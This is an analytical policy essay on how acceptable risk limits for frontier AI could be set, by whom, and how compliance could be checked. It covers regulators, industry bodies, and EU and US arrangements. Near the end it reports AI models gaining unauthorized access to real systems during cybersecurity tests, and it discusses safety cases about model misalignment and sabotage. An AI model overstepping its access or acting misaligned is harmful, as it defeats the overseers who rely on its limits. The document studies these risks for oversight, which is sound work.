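The AI industry's main objection is that frontier AI lacks the kind of evidence on which aviation bases its numbers. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded, notes that aviation regulators can draw on accident data and "well-understood failure modes". Frontier AI has little history and could fail in ways that nobody has seen. Experts raised the same concern at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, which the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

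The objection identifies a real problem with measurement, but it has little effect on which limit to choose. A thousand deaths are no more acceptable when engineers can't explain the cause. If nobody can tell whether a model's risk is above or below 1 in 100,000, a regulator needs a rule for systems that haven't been shown to meet the limit, rather than a looser limit.

The Federal Aviation Administration exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its general probability requirement, because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to calculate their probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Koessler and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, at least for now. Regulators or companies would choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds.

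Some AI systems don't need an analogy because they are used where risk limits already exist. Khlaaf and West argue that AI in defense and other safety-critical systems must meet those limits. For example, a state's limit for drinking water applies to the chlorine controller whether a person, a simple circuit or a language model operates the pump.

Setting a limit for general-purpose AI is harder, because copying one from another industry also means copying a judgment about that industry's benefits. HSE notes that electricity kills about 1 person in a million each year but saves many more through heating, lighting and life-support machines. A chemical plant's products may be worth a modest risk to its neighbors, while an AI that cured several common diseases might be worth a larger one. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and concluded that no other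 sector resembles it in every important respect. They still favor borrowing from these sectors, partly because the alternative has often been to wait for a disaster. The United States, for example, passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed.

### Weighing harms against benefits

A regulator who distrusts analogies can try to calculate the limit directly. In the earlier precaution model, a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, equivalent to about a million deaths, and the best yearly risk for society as a whole was 1 in 50,000. HSE's criterion, scaled in proportion to a million deaths, would limit the yearly risk to 1 in 100 million, which is 2,000 times stricter.

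On the model's invented cost curve, meeting the stricter limit would cost another $1.5 billion a year and prevent about 20 expected deaths a year. The extra spending would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it comes to roughly $76 million per death prevented and the official value of a life is about $10 million. HSE, however, deliberately favors safety by asking whether costs are grossly out of proportion to benefits. If a regulator required developers to spend up to ten dollars to prevent one dollar of expected harm, the limit calculated from the model would tighten from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000.

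This calculation covers the cost of precautions but not the value of the technology, which is harder to estimate. Koessler and colleagues describe one attempt, in which maritime regulators used aviation's revenues and safety record to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, then applied that ratio to ships. The method would work poorly for AI because a developer's revenue reflects little of the public benefit.

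Large benefits can lead people to accept more risk than any limit discussed so far allows. In Jones's calculations, even quite cautious people would accept a one-time extinction risk of 1.9% in exchange for 10% yearly growth. The nuclear rule allows a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, which would take 38,000 years to add up to 1.9%. The two levels of risk differ so widely because nuclear power makes people's lives slightly better, whereas Jones's AI would double consumption about every seven years.

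Both can still have a place in a framework. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting the benefits when choosing the limit but not when checking a particular system against it. Otherwise a developer whose system failed the check could always argue that it was exceptionally useful. A version of HSE's bands would also help with AI. The expected benefits could justify a higher upper limit, but a developer below it would still have to take every reasonable precaution, including proper security, however large the benefits it promised.

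### What no formula settles

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and the limits from other industries don't count them. If a regulator scaled a limit in proportion to lives lost, counting 80 billion future people as well as the 8 billion alive now would make it 11 times stricter, and counting 8 trillion would make it about 1,000 times stricter. Someone who thinks that failing to be born harms nobody would not tighten the limit for future people. HSE acknowledges that there are no generally agreed weights for the fear of irreversible harm to future generations, and more accident data wouldn't supply them.

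Regulators must also decide what to do when the size of the risk is uncertain. Suppose half of a panel of experts put a model's yearly chance of killing 1,000 people at 1 in 10,000 and the other half put it at 1 in 1,000,000. The average is about 1 in 20,000, which is five times a limit of 1 in 100,000, yet half the panel thinks the model is well within that limit. A regulator who goes by the average may hold back a safe and useful model, but one who accepts the lower estimate may approve a model that causes a disaster. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, which here favors the higher estimate, but the size of that margin is again a matter of judgment.

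Setting a limit on risk also requires choosing a time period. A yearly limit suits a nuclear reactor because a meltdown happens in a particular year. But a terrorist group might take several years to turn a model's advice into a weapon, so a rule that counted only harm within 12 months of release would miss the attack. The rule should count all the harm that a year's use of the model is expected to cause, whenever it happens.

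### Asking the public

Surveys ask people what they want instead of guessing, and they avoid Starr's assumption that past behavior reveals present wishes. But Otway and Cohen warn that people are poor intuitive statisticians. A survey that asks whether people worry about AI will not produce a limit. A better survey would describe the benefits on offer, also ask the same question about a dam or a chemical plant, and give different respondents different probabilities. If as many people accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 as accept 1 in 10 million, the survey has measured their general attitude to AI rather than their risk tolerance.

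Public consultations can also reveal reactions that probabilities don't measure. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain's safety authorities proposed licensing companies that run adventure activities. They acknowledged that few people had died in such activities and that licensing was normally for much more dangerous work, such as storing explosives. The public supported the licenses anyway. HSE attributes this to society expecting an especially high standard of care from organizations that look after young people. People might likewise demand a stricter limit for AI than for a chemical plant with the same death toll, perhaps because they distrust the developers or never agreed to be exposed to the risk.

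Participants at the Paris summit called for continuing public involvement in setting limits for AI, and warned that precise probabilities can hide the value judgments behind them. Putting the choice in terms people can picture would help. For example, a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk of an AI disaster that kills 1,000 or more people allows about a 1 in 1,250 chance of such a disaster during an 80-year lifetime.

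## Deciding who sets the level

Even a regulator who copies a limit from nuclear power has to decide that AI deserves the same limit. Someone must therefore estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe and decide how likely is too likely. The estimate takes technical knowledge, which developers have most of. The decision is a judgment about what people should have to put up with, and knowing how a model works gives an engineer no special right to make it for them. According to Khlaaf and West, Chauncey Starr also thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

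### Six candidates

| Who sets the limit | What it knows | Whose interests it serves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Its own models, including unreleased ones | Its owners, and the public as far as its leaders care | It ignores most harm to outsiders, or loosens its limit when rivals catch up |
| An industry body | Several developers' models and methods | Its member companies | It protects its members instead of the public |
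| A licensed private body | Whatever its clients show it | Paying clients and the government that licenses it | It attracts clients by being lenient |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it inspect | The public, as the law and the current government see it | It lacks expertise, or gives in to companies or politicians |
| A legislature | Voters' wishes better than the technology | Voters, and sometimes donors | It acts late, or passes a law too vague to apply |
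| Governments acting together | Whatever members agree to share | More of the people at risk than any one country does | They never agree, or settle for what the least careful member will accept |

No candidate for setting the acceptable level of risk is best in every respect. The developer knows the most about its models but has the weakest claim to speak for outsiders, while roughly the reverse is true of a legislature.

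### The case for a public limit

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry should not set the limit alone, mainly because countries and institutions differ in how much harm they can bear and how much they will accept. A rich country might withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic for a poor one. A system that works badly for one group can also cause deeper resentment in places where that group has been mistreated in the past. A company has no obvious way to settle such differences on everyone's behalf.

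They also write that industry self-regulation has shown "inadequate capacity" to deal with large-scale harms. They offer little evidence for this, but some came later, when Stelling and colleagues gave developers near-zero scores for public input.

Under their proposal, researchers and civil society groups would assess how severe large-scale harms could be, regulators would set acceptable levels, and developers would have to show that their models stay within them. Governments would need their own experts to check developers' claims. Britain took a similar approach at Canvey Island, where ministers rather than analysts judged the risk.

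Raman and colleagues explain who should set the limits much more clearly than what the limits should be. They deliberately leave the final red lines to others, and one of their sample limits, on misinformation, uses the placeholders "x%" and "y%" instead of figures. For chemical and biological weapons, they recommend a capability threshold under which a model should not be substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as technical manuals. A regulator who adopted all of these recommendations would still have to decide how many deaths are acceptable to risk.

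### What experts prefer

Three groups of researchers have asked experts about this, but each asked a different question.

Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists, in fields ranging from AI safety to critical infrastructure, to rate 27 possible safety measures. Raman and colleagues report that between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the limits on intolerable risk. The range probably reflects separate ratings for different kinds of risk. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment once a model passed a limit. Because a third party could be a regulator, a standards body or an auditor, the result shows more clearly that the specialists didn't want developers to set the limits than that they wanted a government to do so.

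Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On who should set the limits, they could rate five options:

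- companies alone
- governments alone
- companies now and governments eventually
- companies and governments together
- panels of stakeholders

Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the limits alone. They wanted limits that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. They did not agree on how to justify any particular limit. Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked participants whether limits were a good idea, so the survey may have implied that they were.

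*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks and judged who was most vulnerable to each and who was most responsible for addressing it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, including governments, regulators and standards bodies.

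This supports the premise that much of the harm would fall on outsiders, but it doesn't settle who should set the limit. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of being able to address a risk, being obliged to, and being in a position to let the harm happen by doing nothing. An organization can be responsible in all three senses without having the right to set the limit, just as a driver is responsible for braking but doesn't choose the speed limit.

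All three samples consist of specialists, whose opinions are good evidence about whether a limit is workable but weaker evidence about who has the right to impose one.

### Objections to a government limit

One objection to having a standards body such as NIST set the level is that its staff are experts in measurement, and nobody elected them to decide how many deaths Americans should accept. A number in the AI RMF would also only be advice, and developers who disliked it might abandon the rest of the framework. This is a good defense of NIST's decision to leave the level blank, but it doesn't justify Congress or a regulator doing the same.

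A regulator has the authority to impose a limit but may lack the information to apply it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that outside evaluators now get access to frontier models only when a company allows it, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. The people who know how to test such models increasingly work in the private sector. Even a strict limit might achieve very little if the regulator had to rely on developers' own risk estimates and those were too optimistic.

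Rules can also go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many rules for identifying frontier models would have missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training that the drafters had not anticipated. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so the idea of regulating "a model" may not last.

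But these are mainly problems with technical rules. A limit in deaths per year doesn't become obsolete when someone invents a new way to train a model. HSE's three bands, for example, have lasted since 2001. The tests and capability thresholds used to apply such a limit go out of date quickly. A legislature could therefore set the level, which should rarely change, and let a regulator revise the tests as often as the technology requires. It could also give the regulator a legal right to examine the models.

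### Letting private bodies do it

Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough and proposes that government license several competing private bodies. Each would check whether developers met a "heightened standard of care". Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could examine a whole company, including its internal practices, instead of one model at a time. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

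Competition between private bodies can produce cheaper and better methods of checking, but it is a bad way to choose the level of acceptable risk. Suppose one body certifies only developers whose yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, while another accepts 1 in 1,000. A developer could save a lot of money by going to the second. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the most reliable safeguard would be a minimum standard that every licensed body had to enforce. The government would then set the risk tolerance, and the private bodies would check that developers met it.

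Protection from lawsuits can also increase the risk. If it halved what the developer in the precaution model had at stake, the residual risk the developer chose would double, from 1 in 500 a year to 1 in 250. The private body's standard would have to be strict enough to more than offset this increase to make anyone safer.

American AI companies have been moving toward an industry body instead. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on a standards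 body, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

An industry body could solve the problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. If every developer has to stop at the same point, none of them loses customers by stopping. In the precaution model, competition doubles the yearly risk, and a binding agreement among all developers would bring it back down to 1 in 500. That is still 100 times the level that is best for everyone, and the companies would still be deciding, now jointly, how much risk other people should bear.

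Funding is another weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but critics still worry that the public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The article therefore recommends that AI companies not fund the work of defining "safe", although they could pay for shared testing equipment. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, also draws on financial regulation and concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

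FINRA also works within securities laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject its rules. An AI body modeled on FINRA but not bound by a limit set by public authorities would have much more discretion than FINRA does.

### Governments with their own reasons to take risks

A government can also set the limit too loosely. Khlaaf and West mostly blame AI companies and safety organizations for using a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker limits. But they also see the military emphasis of US AI policy as a step toward accepting more risk to individuals. They cite Starr, who observed that autocratic governments and military organizations put the welfare of the regime first, whereas democracies also weigh the risk to each person.

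Their evidence is historical, and they do not compare the limits that different governments have set. Starr proposed an explicit limit on deaths from nuclear power while the United States was in a nuclear arms race, which suggests that a country can do better. Still, the warning is plausible, because a country that caused an AI catastrophe would bear only part of the harm.

The precaution model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the $10 trillion of harm fell evenly on the world's population. Americans, about 4% of that population, would bear $400 billion. A US government that counted only their losses would choose a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. That is four times stricter than the developer's choice and 25 times looser than the level that is best for everyone. If the government also thought that every dollar spent on safety cost the country another dollar in lost advantage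 over China, it would choose 1 in 1,000.

Governments acting together would count more of the harm. A group representing half the world's people would choose a risk of 1 in 25,000, only twice the ideal level, so governments could remove most of the gap without every country agreeing. But the group would need to include the countries where frontier developers work, or those developers could carry on as before.

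The governments that agreed in Seoul to develop shared limits intended to do so before the Paris summit in February 2025, but Khlaaf and West wrote that year that global efforts had yet to produce an agreed risk tolerance for AI. The differences that Raman and colleagues give as a reason for public limits also make a shared limit harder to negotiate, because a country that expects to profit from frontier AI may accept a risk that a country with no AI industry would refuse.

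### Europe lets the developer propose and the regulator object

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify how much of this risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose final text the European Commission published in July 2025.

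Under the code, the developer writes its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It must justify them, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets them. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, so a developer can comply without stating a probability of catastrophe. The developer sends its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

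The developer still sets its own risk tolerance, but it has to defend it to the Commission, which can object. The Commission can evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin on August 2, 2026. They also cover developers that never signed the code, such as Meta, which refused to sign when the code came out.

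For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $900 million. In the precaution model, moving to the level of precaution that is best for everyone would cost the developer a net $723 million a year. It would therefore comply if it were sure that it would otherwise be fined the maximum every year, but not if it thought the chance was only 50%. The power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent.

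The arrangement makes good use of developers' knowledge and lets the criteria change with the technology. Its weakness is that the AI Office has no public number to compare a developer's criteria with. Two developers could propose very different levels of risk and both give plausible reasons. How much the review tightens those levels will become clear only when the AI Office publicly accepts some criteria and rejects others.

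### Washington's unpublished threshold

The US government has become heavily involved in frontier model releases without publishing a limit. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. Agencies create a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers to give it access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

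The order expressly does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing". But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly worries that a president with secret criteria could approve one company's model and block a competitor's for personal or political reasons. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters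 and auditors to a regulator under White House control.

The administration finalized the voluntary testing framework that the order called for by August 3, but an official gave no details of its contents, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House the next day, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right has called for the framework's publication. The White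 House had still not released the text on September 10, CBS News (2026) reported, and it does not appear to have done so since.

Federal policy has since moved closer to the industry-body model. Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to an accord that includes independent safety evaluations and encourages the companies to set standards together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) expects the government's new Super Intelligence Force to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization, and to assess whether that organization's standards could weaken the US position against China. Khlaaf and West warn about this kind of pressure. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had begun work by October 16 with a 120-day deadline and had told AI companies to report incidents.

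Under Executive Order 14409, the government, not the developer, decides which models are capable enough to need its attention. But the test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone start an epidemic might not qualify. The test also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable after safeguards, and neither do the developers' own capability thresholds.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money, check the government's standards. This would help catch technical errors while keeping the test secret. Secrecy is useful because a developer who knew the test could train a model to score below the threshold, and details of the test might help attackers.

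Those reasons don't apply to the risk tolerance itself. A hacker learns nothing useful from knowing that the government accepts a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. But without a published figure, the public can't tell whether the government's limit is stricter than the developers' own. A company that follows the AI RMF can't adopt the government's limit either, even though NIST tells companies to put existing rules before their own judgment.

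## Applying an outside limit to a model and checking compliance

Suppose a legislature adopts the limit proposed earlier, under which frontier AI as a whole may create at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Testers can measure a model's abilities and how often its safeguards fail, but not its yearly chance of causing mass death. Someone therefore has to convert the limit into thresholds for what testers can measure, and someone else has to check the conversion.

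### From a yearly limit to a release decision

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt a method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Its core has three steps:

1. **Divide the limit.** The limit works like a budget. A developer allots part of it to cyberattacks, part to biological attacks, part to loss of control over the model and so on, and the parts can't add up to more than the whole.
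2. **Model the steps to harm.** Experts break each route to a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one.
3. **Pair each capability level with the safeguards it requires.** The better a model is at something dangerous, the less often its safeguards may fail.

If the safeguards miss their target, the developer stops development until they meet it. Campos and colleagues imagine a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. To keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%, its developer might need a specified level of security against theft of the model.

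Most of this work can happen before the final training run, because developers can roughly forecast a model's abilities from the computing power they plan to use. Starting early is also useful because strong security takes a long time to build, and it means nobody has to choose a safeguard target just before a launch.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, and that developers should set their own only while no such limit exists.

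### A worked misuse case

The figures in this example are invented, and for now one kind of attack gets the whole limit. Suppose terrorists make two serious attempts a year to build a biological weapon with a model's help. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time if the model helps and never succeeds otherwise. A successful attack has a 5% chance of killing 1,000 or more people. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is

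2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. That is 100 times the limit, so the safeguards may fail in at most 1% of attempts.

"Fail" has to mean that a terrorist gets the help, not that the model answers one request. If a filter stops 99% of requests and a terrorist sends 100, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the requests are independent. xAI's limit has this weakness because it is measured per question rather than per attacker.

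The same calculation gives the safeguards that each capability level requires.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help | Yearly risk without safeguards | Highest permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |

A model that raised the chance of success to only 0.01% would just meet the limit without safeguards. The capability threshold therefore belongs at that point, and a developer can justify it by the limit instead of relying on intuition.

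Dividing the limit makes the targets stricter. If biological attacks get only a quarter of the budget, the permitted failure rate in the middle row falls from 1% to 0.25%. A regulator also can't judge one company's safeguards without knowing about other companies' safeguards. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, each with safeguards that fail independently in 1% of attempts, and the terrorists try all five. They will get help from at least one about 4.9% of the time, which puts the total risk at about 1 in 20,000, five times the limit.

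### When the estimate could be off by a factor of ten

The table's three rows could also describe a single model that experts disagree about. If their estimates of an attempt's chance of success range from 0.1% to 10%, the permitted failure rate ranges from 10% down to 0.1%.

Suppose tests show that the model's safeguards fail in 0.5% of attempts. The risk is then a twentieth of the limit on the low estimate, half the limit on the middle one and five times the limit on the high one, so the limit doesn't settle whether to release the model. It would if the safeguards failed 20% of the time, which is too often on every estimate, or 0.05% of the time, which is acceptable on every estimate.

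As with the divided panel of experts earlier, the regulator then has to choose which estimate to use. If the three success rates are equally likely, they average 3.7% and the permitted failure rate is 0.27%, compared with 0.1% under the highest estimate.

The number of attempts and the chance of mass death are uncertain too. If each could also be ten times higher or lower, the limit can be met without safeguards under the most optimistic combination, but under the most pessimistic one safeguards can fail no more than once in 100,000 attempts. With a range that wide, the safeguards required depend almost entirely on the rule about which estimate to use, rather than on the limit.

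Testing is also limited in how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. To be 95% confident that safeguards fail in no more than 1% of attempts, testers need about 300 realistic attempts without a failure, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000. A skilled team might spend weeks on one serious attempt, so testing is unlikely to demonstrate the 0.1% rate.

### Informing the decision without making it

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless favor limits on risk, mainly because they directly concern harm to society. A capability threshold is only a proxy for that harm, so it can restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. A limit on risk also measures hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, which helps a company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. It leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards. And if someone sets the limit in advance, a company can't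 decide after seeing its results that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

The main argument they give against such limits is the industry's complaint that the estimates are unreliable. They add that the knowledge needed for the estimates is split between organizations. In the misuse case, the developer can test the safeguards, but an intelligence agency is much better placed to estimate how many terrorists will try to get past them.

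Another objection is that general-purpose models resemble electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee every use and aren't responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can specify which harms count. They think the case for a limit is especially strong for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company built the product that caused it. They accept that choosing a limit requires disputed value judgments, but developers already make these whenever they release a model.

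They would use the limit to inform capability thresholds and release decisions, but not as the sole basis for either, because the estimates are so unreliable. If a model exceeded the limit, the company could be required to run further tests or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto.

Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose if the model's benefits are substantial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is a weakness when the limit comes from outside, because a developer with a finished product will often believe that both conditions hold. A regulator can keep this flexibility by granting the exceptions itself and publishing its reasons.

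Campos and colleagues propose a stricter-sounding method in which developers stop when safeguards fall short, based on a measured ability and a measured safeguard rather than an estimate of deaths. A framework could use the risk estimate as advice when setting these pairs of abilities and safeguards, then treat the pairs as binding until someone revises them.

### A safety case, and what has improved

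A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below the limit. Engineers use it to show which claims their conclusion depends on, so a critic can challenge a particular claim. For the misuse example, a safety case would need at least the following claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists make at most two serious attempts a year | Intelligence about armed groups | A government agency |
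| At most 1% succeed with the model's help | Trials in which people attempt harmless substitute tasks with and without the model | Independent biologists |
| At most 5% of successes kill 1,000 people | Studies of past attacks and outbreaks | A public health agency |
| Safeguards fail in at most 1% of attempts | At least 300 realistic attempts to defeat them | Outside testers |
| No other route to harm adds much risk | An open-ended search for missing routes | Outside testers and the regulator |

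Risk modeling has improved since 2024, when Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Campos and colleagues describe a way to relate test scores to real-world risk. Experts would identify the hacking tasks a model must master before it raises a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points, and the test would consist of those tasks.

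Companies' own arguments have also become easier to examine. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting on their own was very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divided its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, assessed separate pathways to harm and listed ways the argument could be wrong.

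Those claims are stated in words, so they can't be compared with a numerical limit until someone assigns numbers to them. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it hasn't noticed is "very unlikely", and that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Suppose the first phrase means 1% and the second means 60%. These are not Anthropic's figures. They give a 0.4% chance that such misalignment exists and is not prevented from doing harm. The rest of the argument would have to justify a 400-fold reduction to reach 1 in 100,000. It might, for example if the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their goals. But a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 10,000 will get a result 100 times lower.

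In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. A developer using Campos and colleagues' method would then no longer know which row of the table applied to its model. The cautious response is to assume a higher capability level until a better test exists.

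Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet verify safety cases about loss of control. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove and that evaluators should focus on producing and publishing evidence. This is a good objection to relying on a safety case for misalignment, because nobody agrees on how to measure its main steps. The objection is weaker against the misuse example, where people at least know what they would need to count.

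### Complying on paper

A developer can meet a limit without making its model any safer, most simply by lowering its risk estimates. Suppose the safeguards in the misuse case actually fail 10% of the time, so the risk is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. If the developer halves all four figures, to one attempt a year, a 0.5% chance of success, a 2.5% chance of mass death and a 5% failure rate, the estimated risk falls to 1 in 160,000 and the model passes. An outsider would struggle to show that any one of those figures was dishonest.

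Independent estimates would help a regulator check whether a developer's model meets the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step in a risk scenario to a different assessor, so that one person estimates the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. The assessors shouldn't know what overall risk estimate the developer needs to meet the limit. A regulator can also make its own estimate, using intelligence that the company lacks, and compare the developer's forecasts with what happens later. If a developer predicted that ten users a month would defeat its filters and 200 did, the regulator should trust its other forecasts less.

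Dividing the risk into small pieces is harder to notice because the estimate for each piece can be accurate. A developer might assess 20 pathogens separately and find a risk of 1 in 200,000 from each. Each risk is within a limit of 1 in 100,000, but together they come to about 1 in 10,000. To catch this, the regulator should require one list of risks, with a total, covering all of a company's models. Campos and colleagues recommend a similar register but suggest recording the residual risk of only the riskiest model, which would understate the total for a company with several dangerous models.

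Baselines can drift, as in the earlier example, where five developers followed the same rule about added risk and together tripled the total risk. Koessler and colleagues think that added risk is usually the right measure where a danger existed before AI, but they note that nobody has settled what the baseline should include. If it includes the models that competitors are expected to release, each company may be reckless because it expects the others to be. A regulator can prevent this by publishing one baseline with a fixed date and having every developer measure added risk from it, in deaths or probabilities instead of percentage increases.

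Capability thresholds can move in the same way. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two 2026 risk reports. When a threshold changes, an outside checker should test the model against both the old and new versions, even though the new one may well be better.

The remaining problem is that the total omits any scenario nobody included, however dangerous. Campos and colleagues would let developers exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. They would also have outsiders explore the model without a fixed list of dangers. These outsiders might find, for example, that a model with little knowledge of biology becomes useful to an attacker who pastes a whole textbook into it.

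Checkers should look for missing records as well as missing scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the omission in August because it was gathering material for METR, an outside organization, to review. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

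Safeguards can also be missing without anyone noticing. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, relating to chemical and biological weapons. In the misuse case, a filter that normally fails 1% of the time but is off for one month a year fails about 9% of the time on average. A safety case therefore needs evidence that the safeguards work and that they were running.

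### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows what an outside checker can find with fairly little access. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

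Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but for a different reason. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance no longer applies once a stronger model is released, whereas good safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve.

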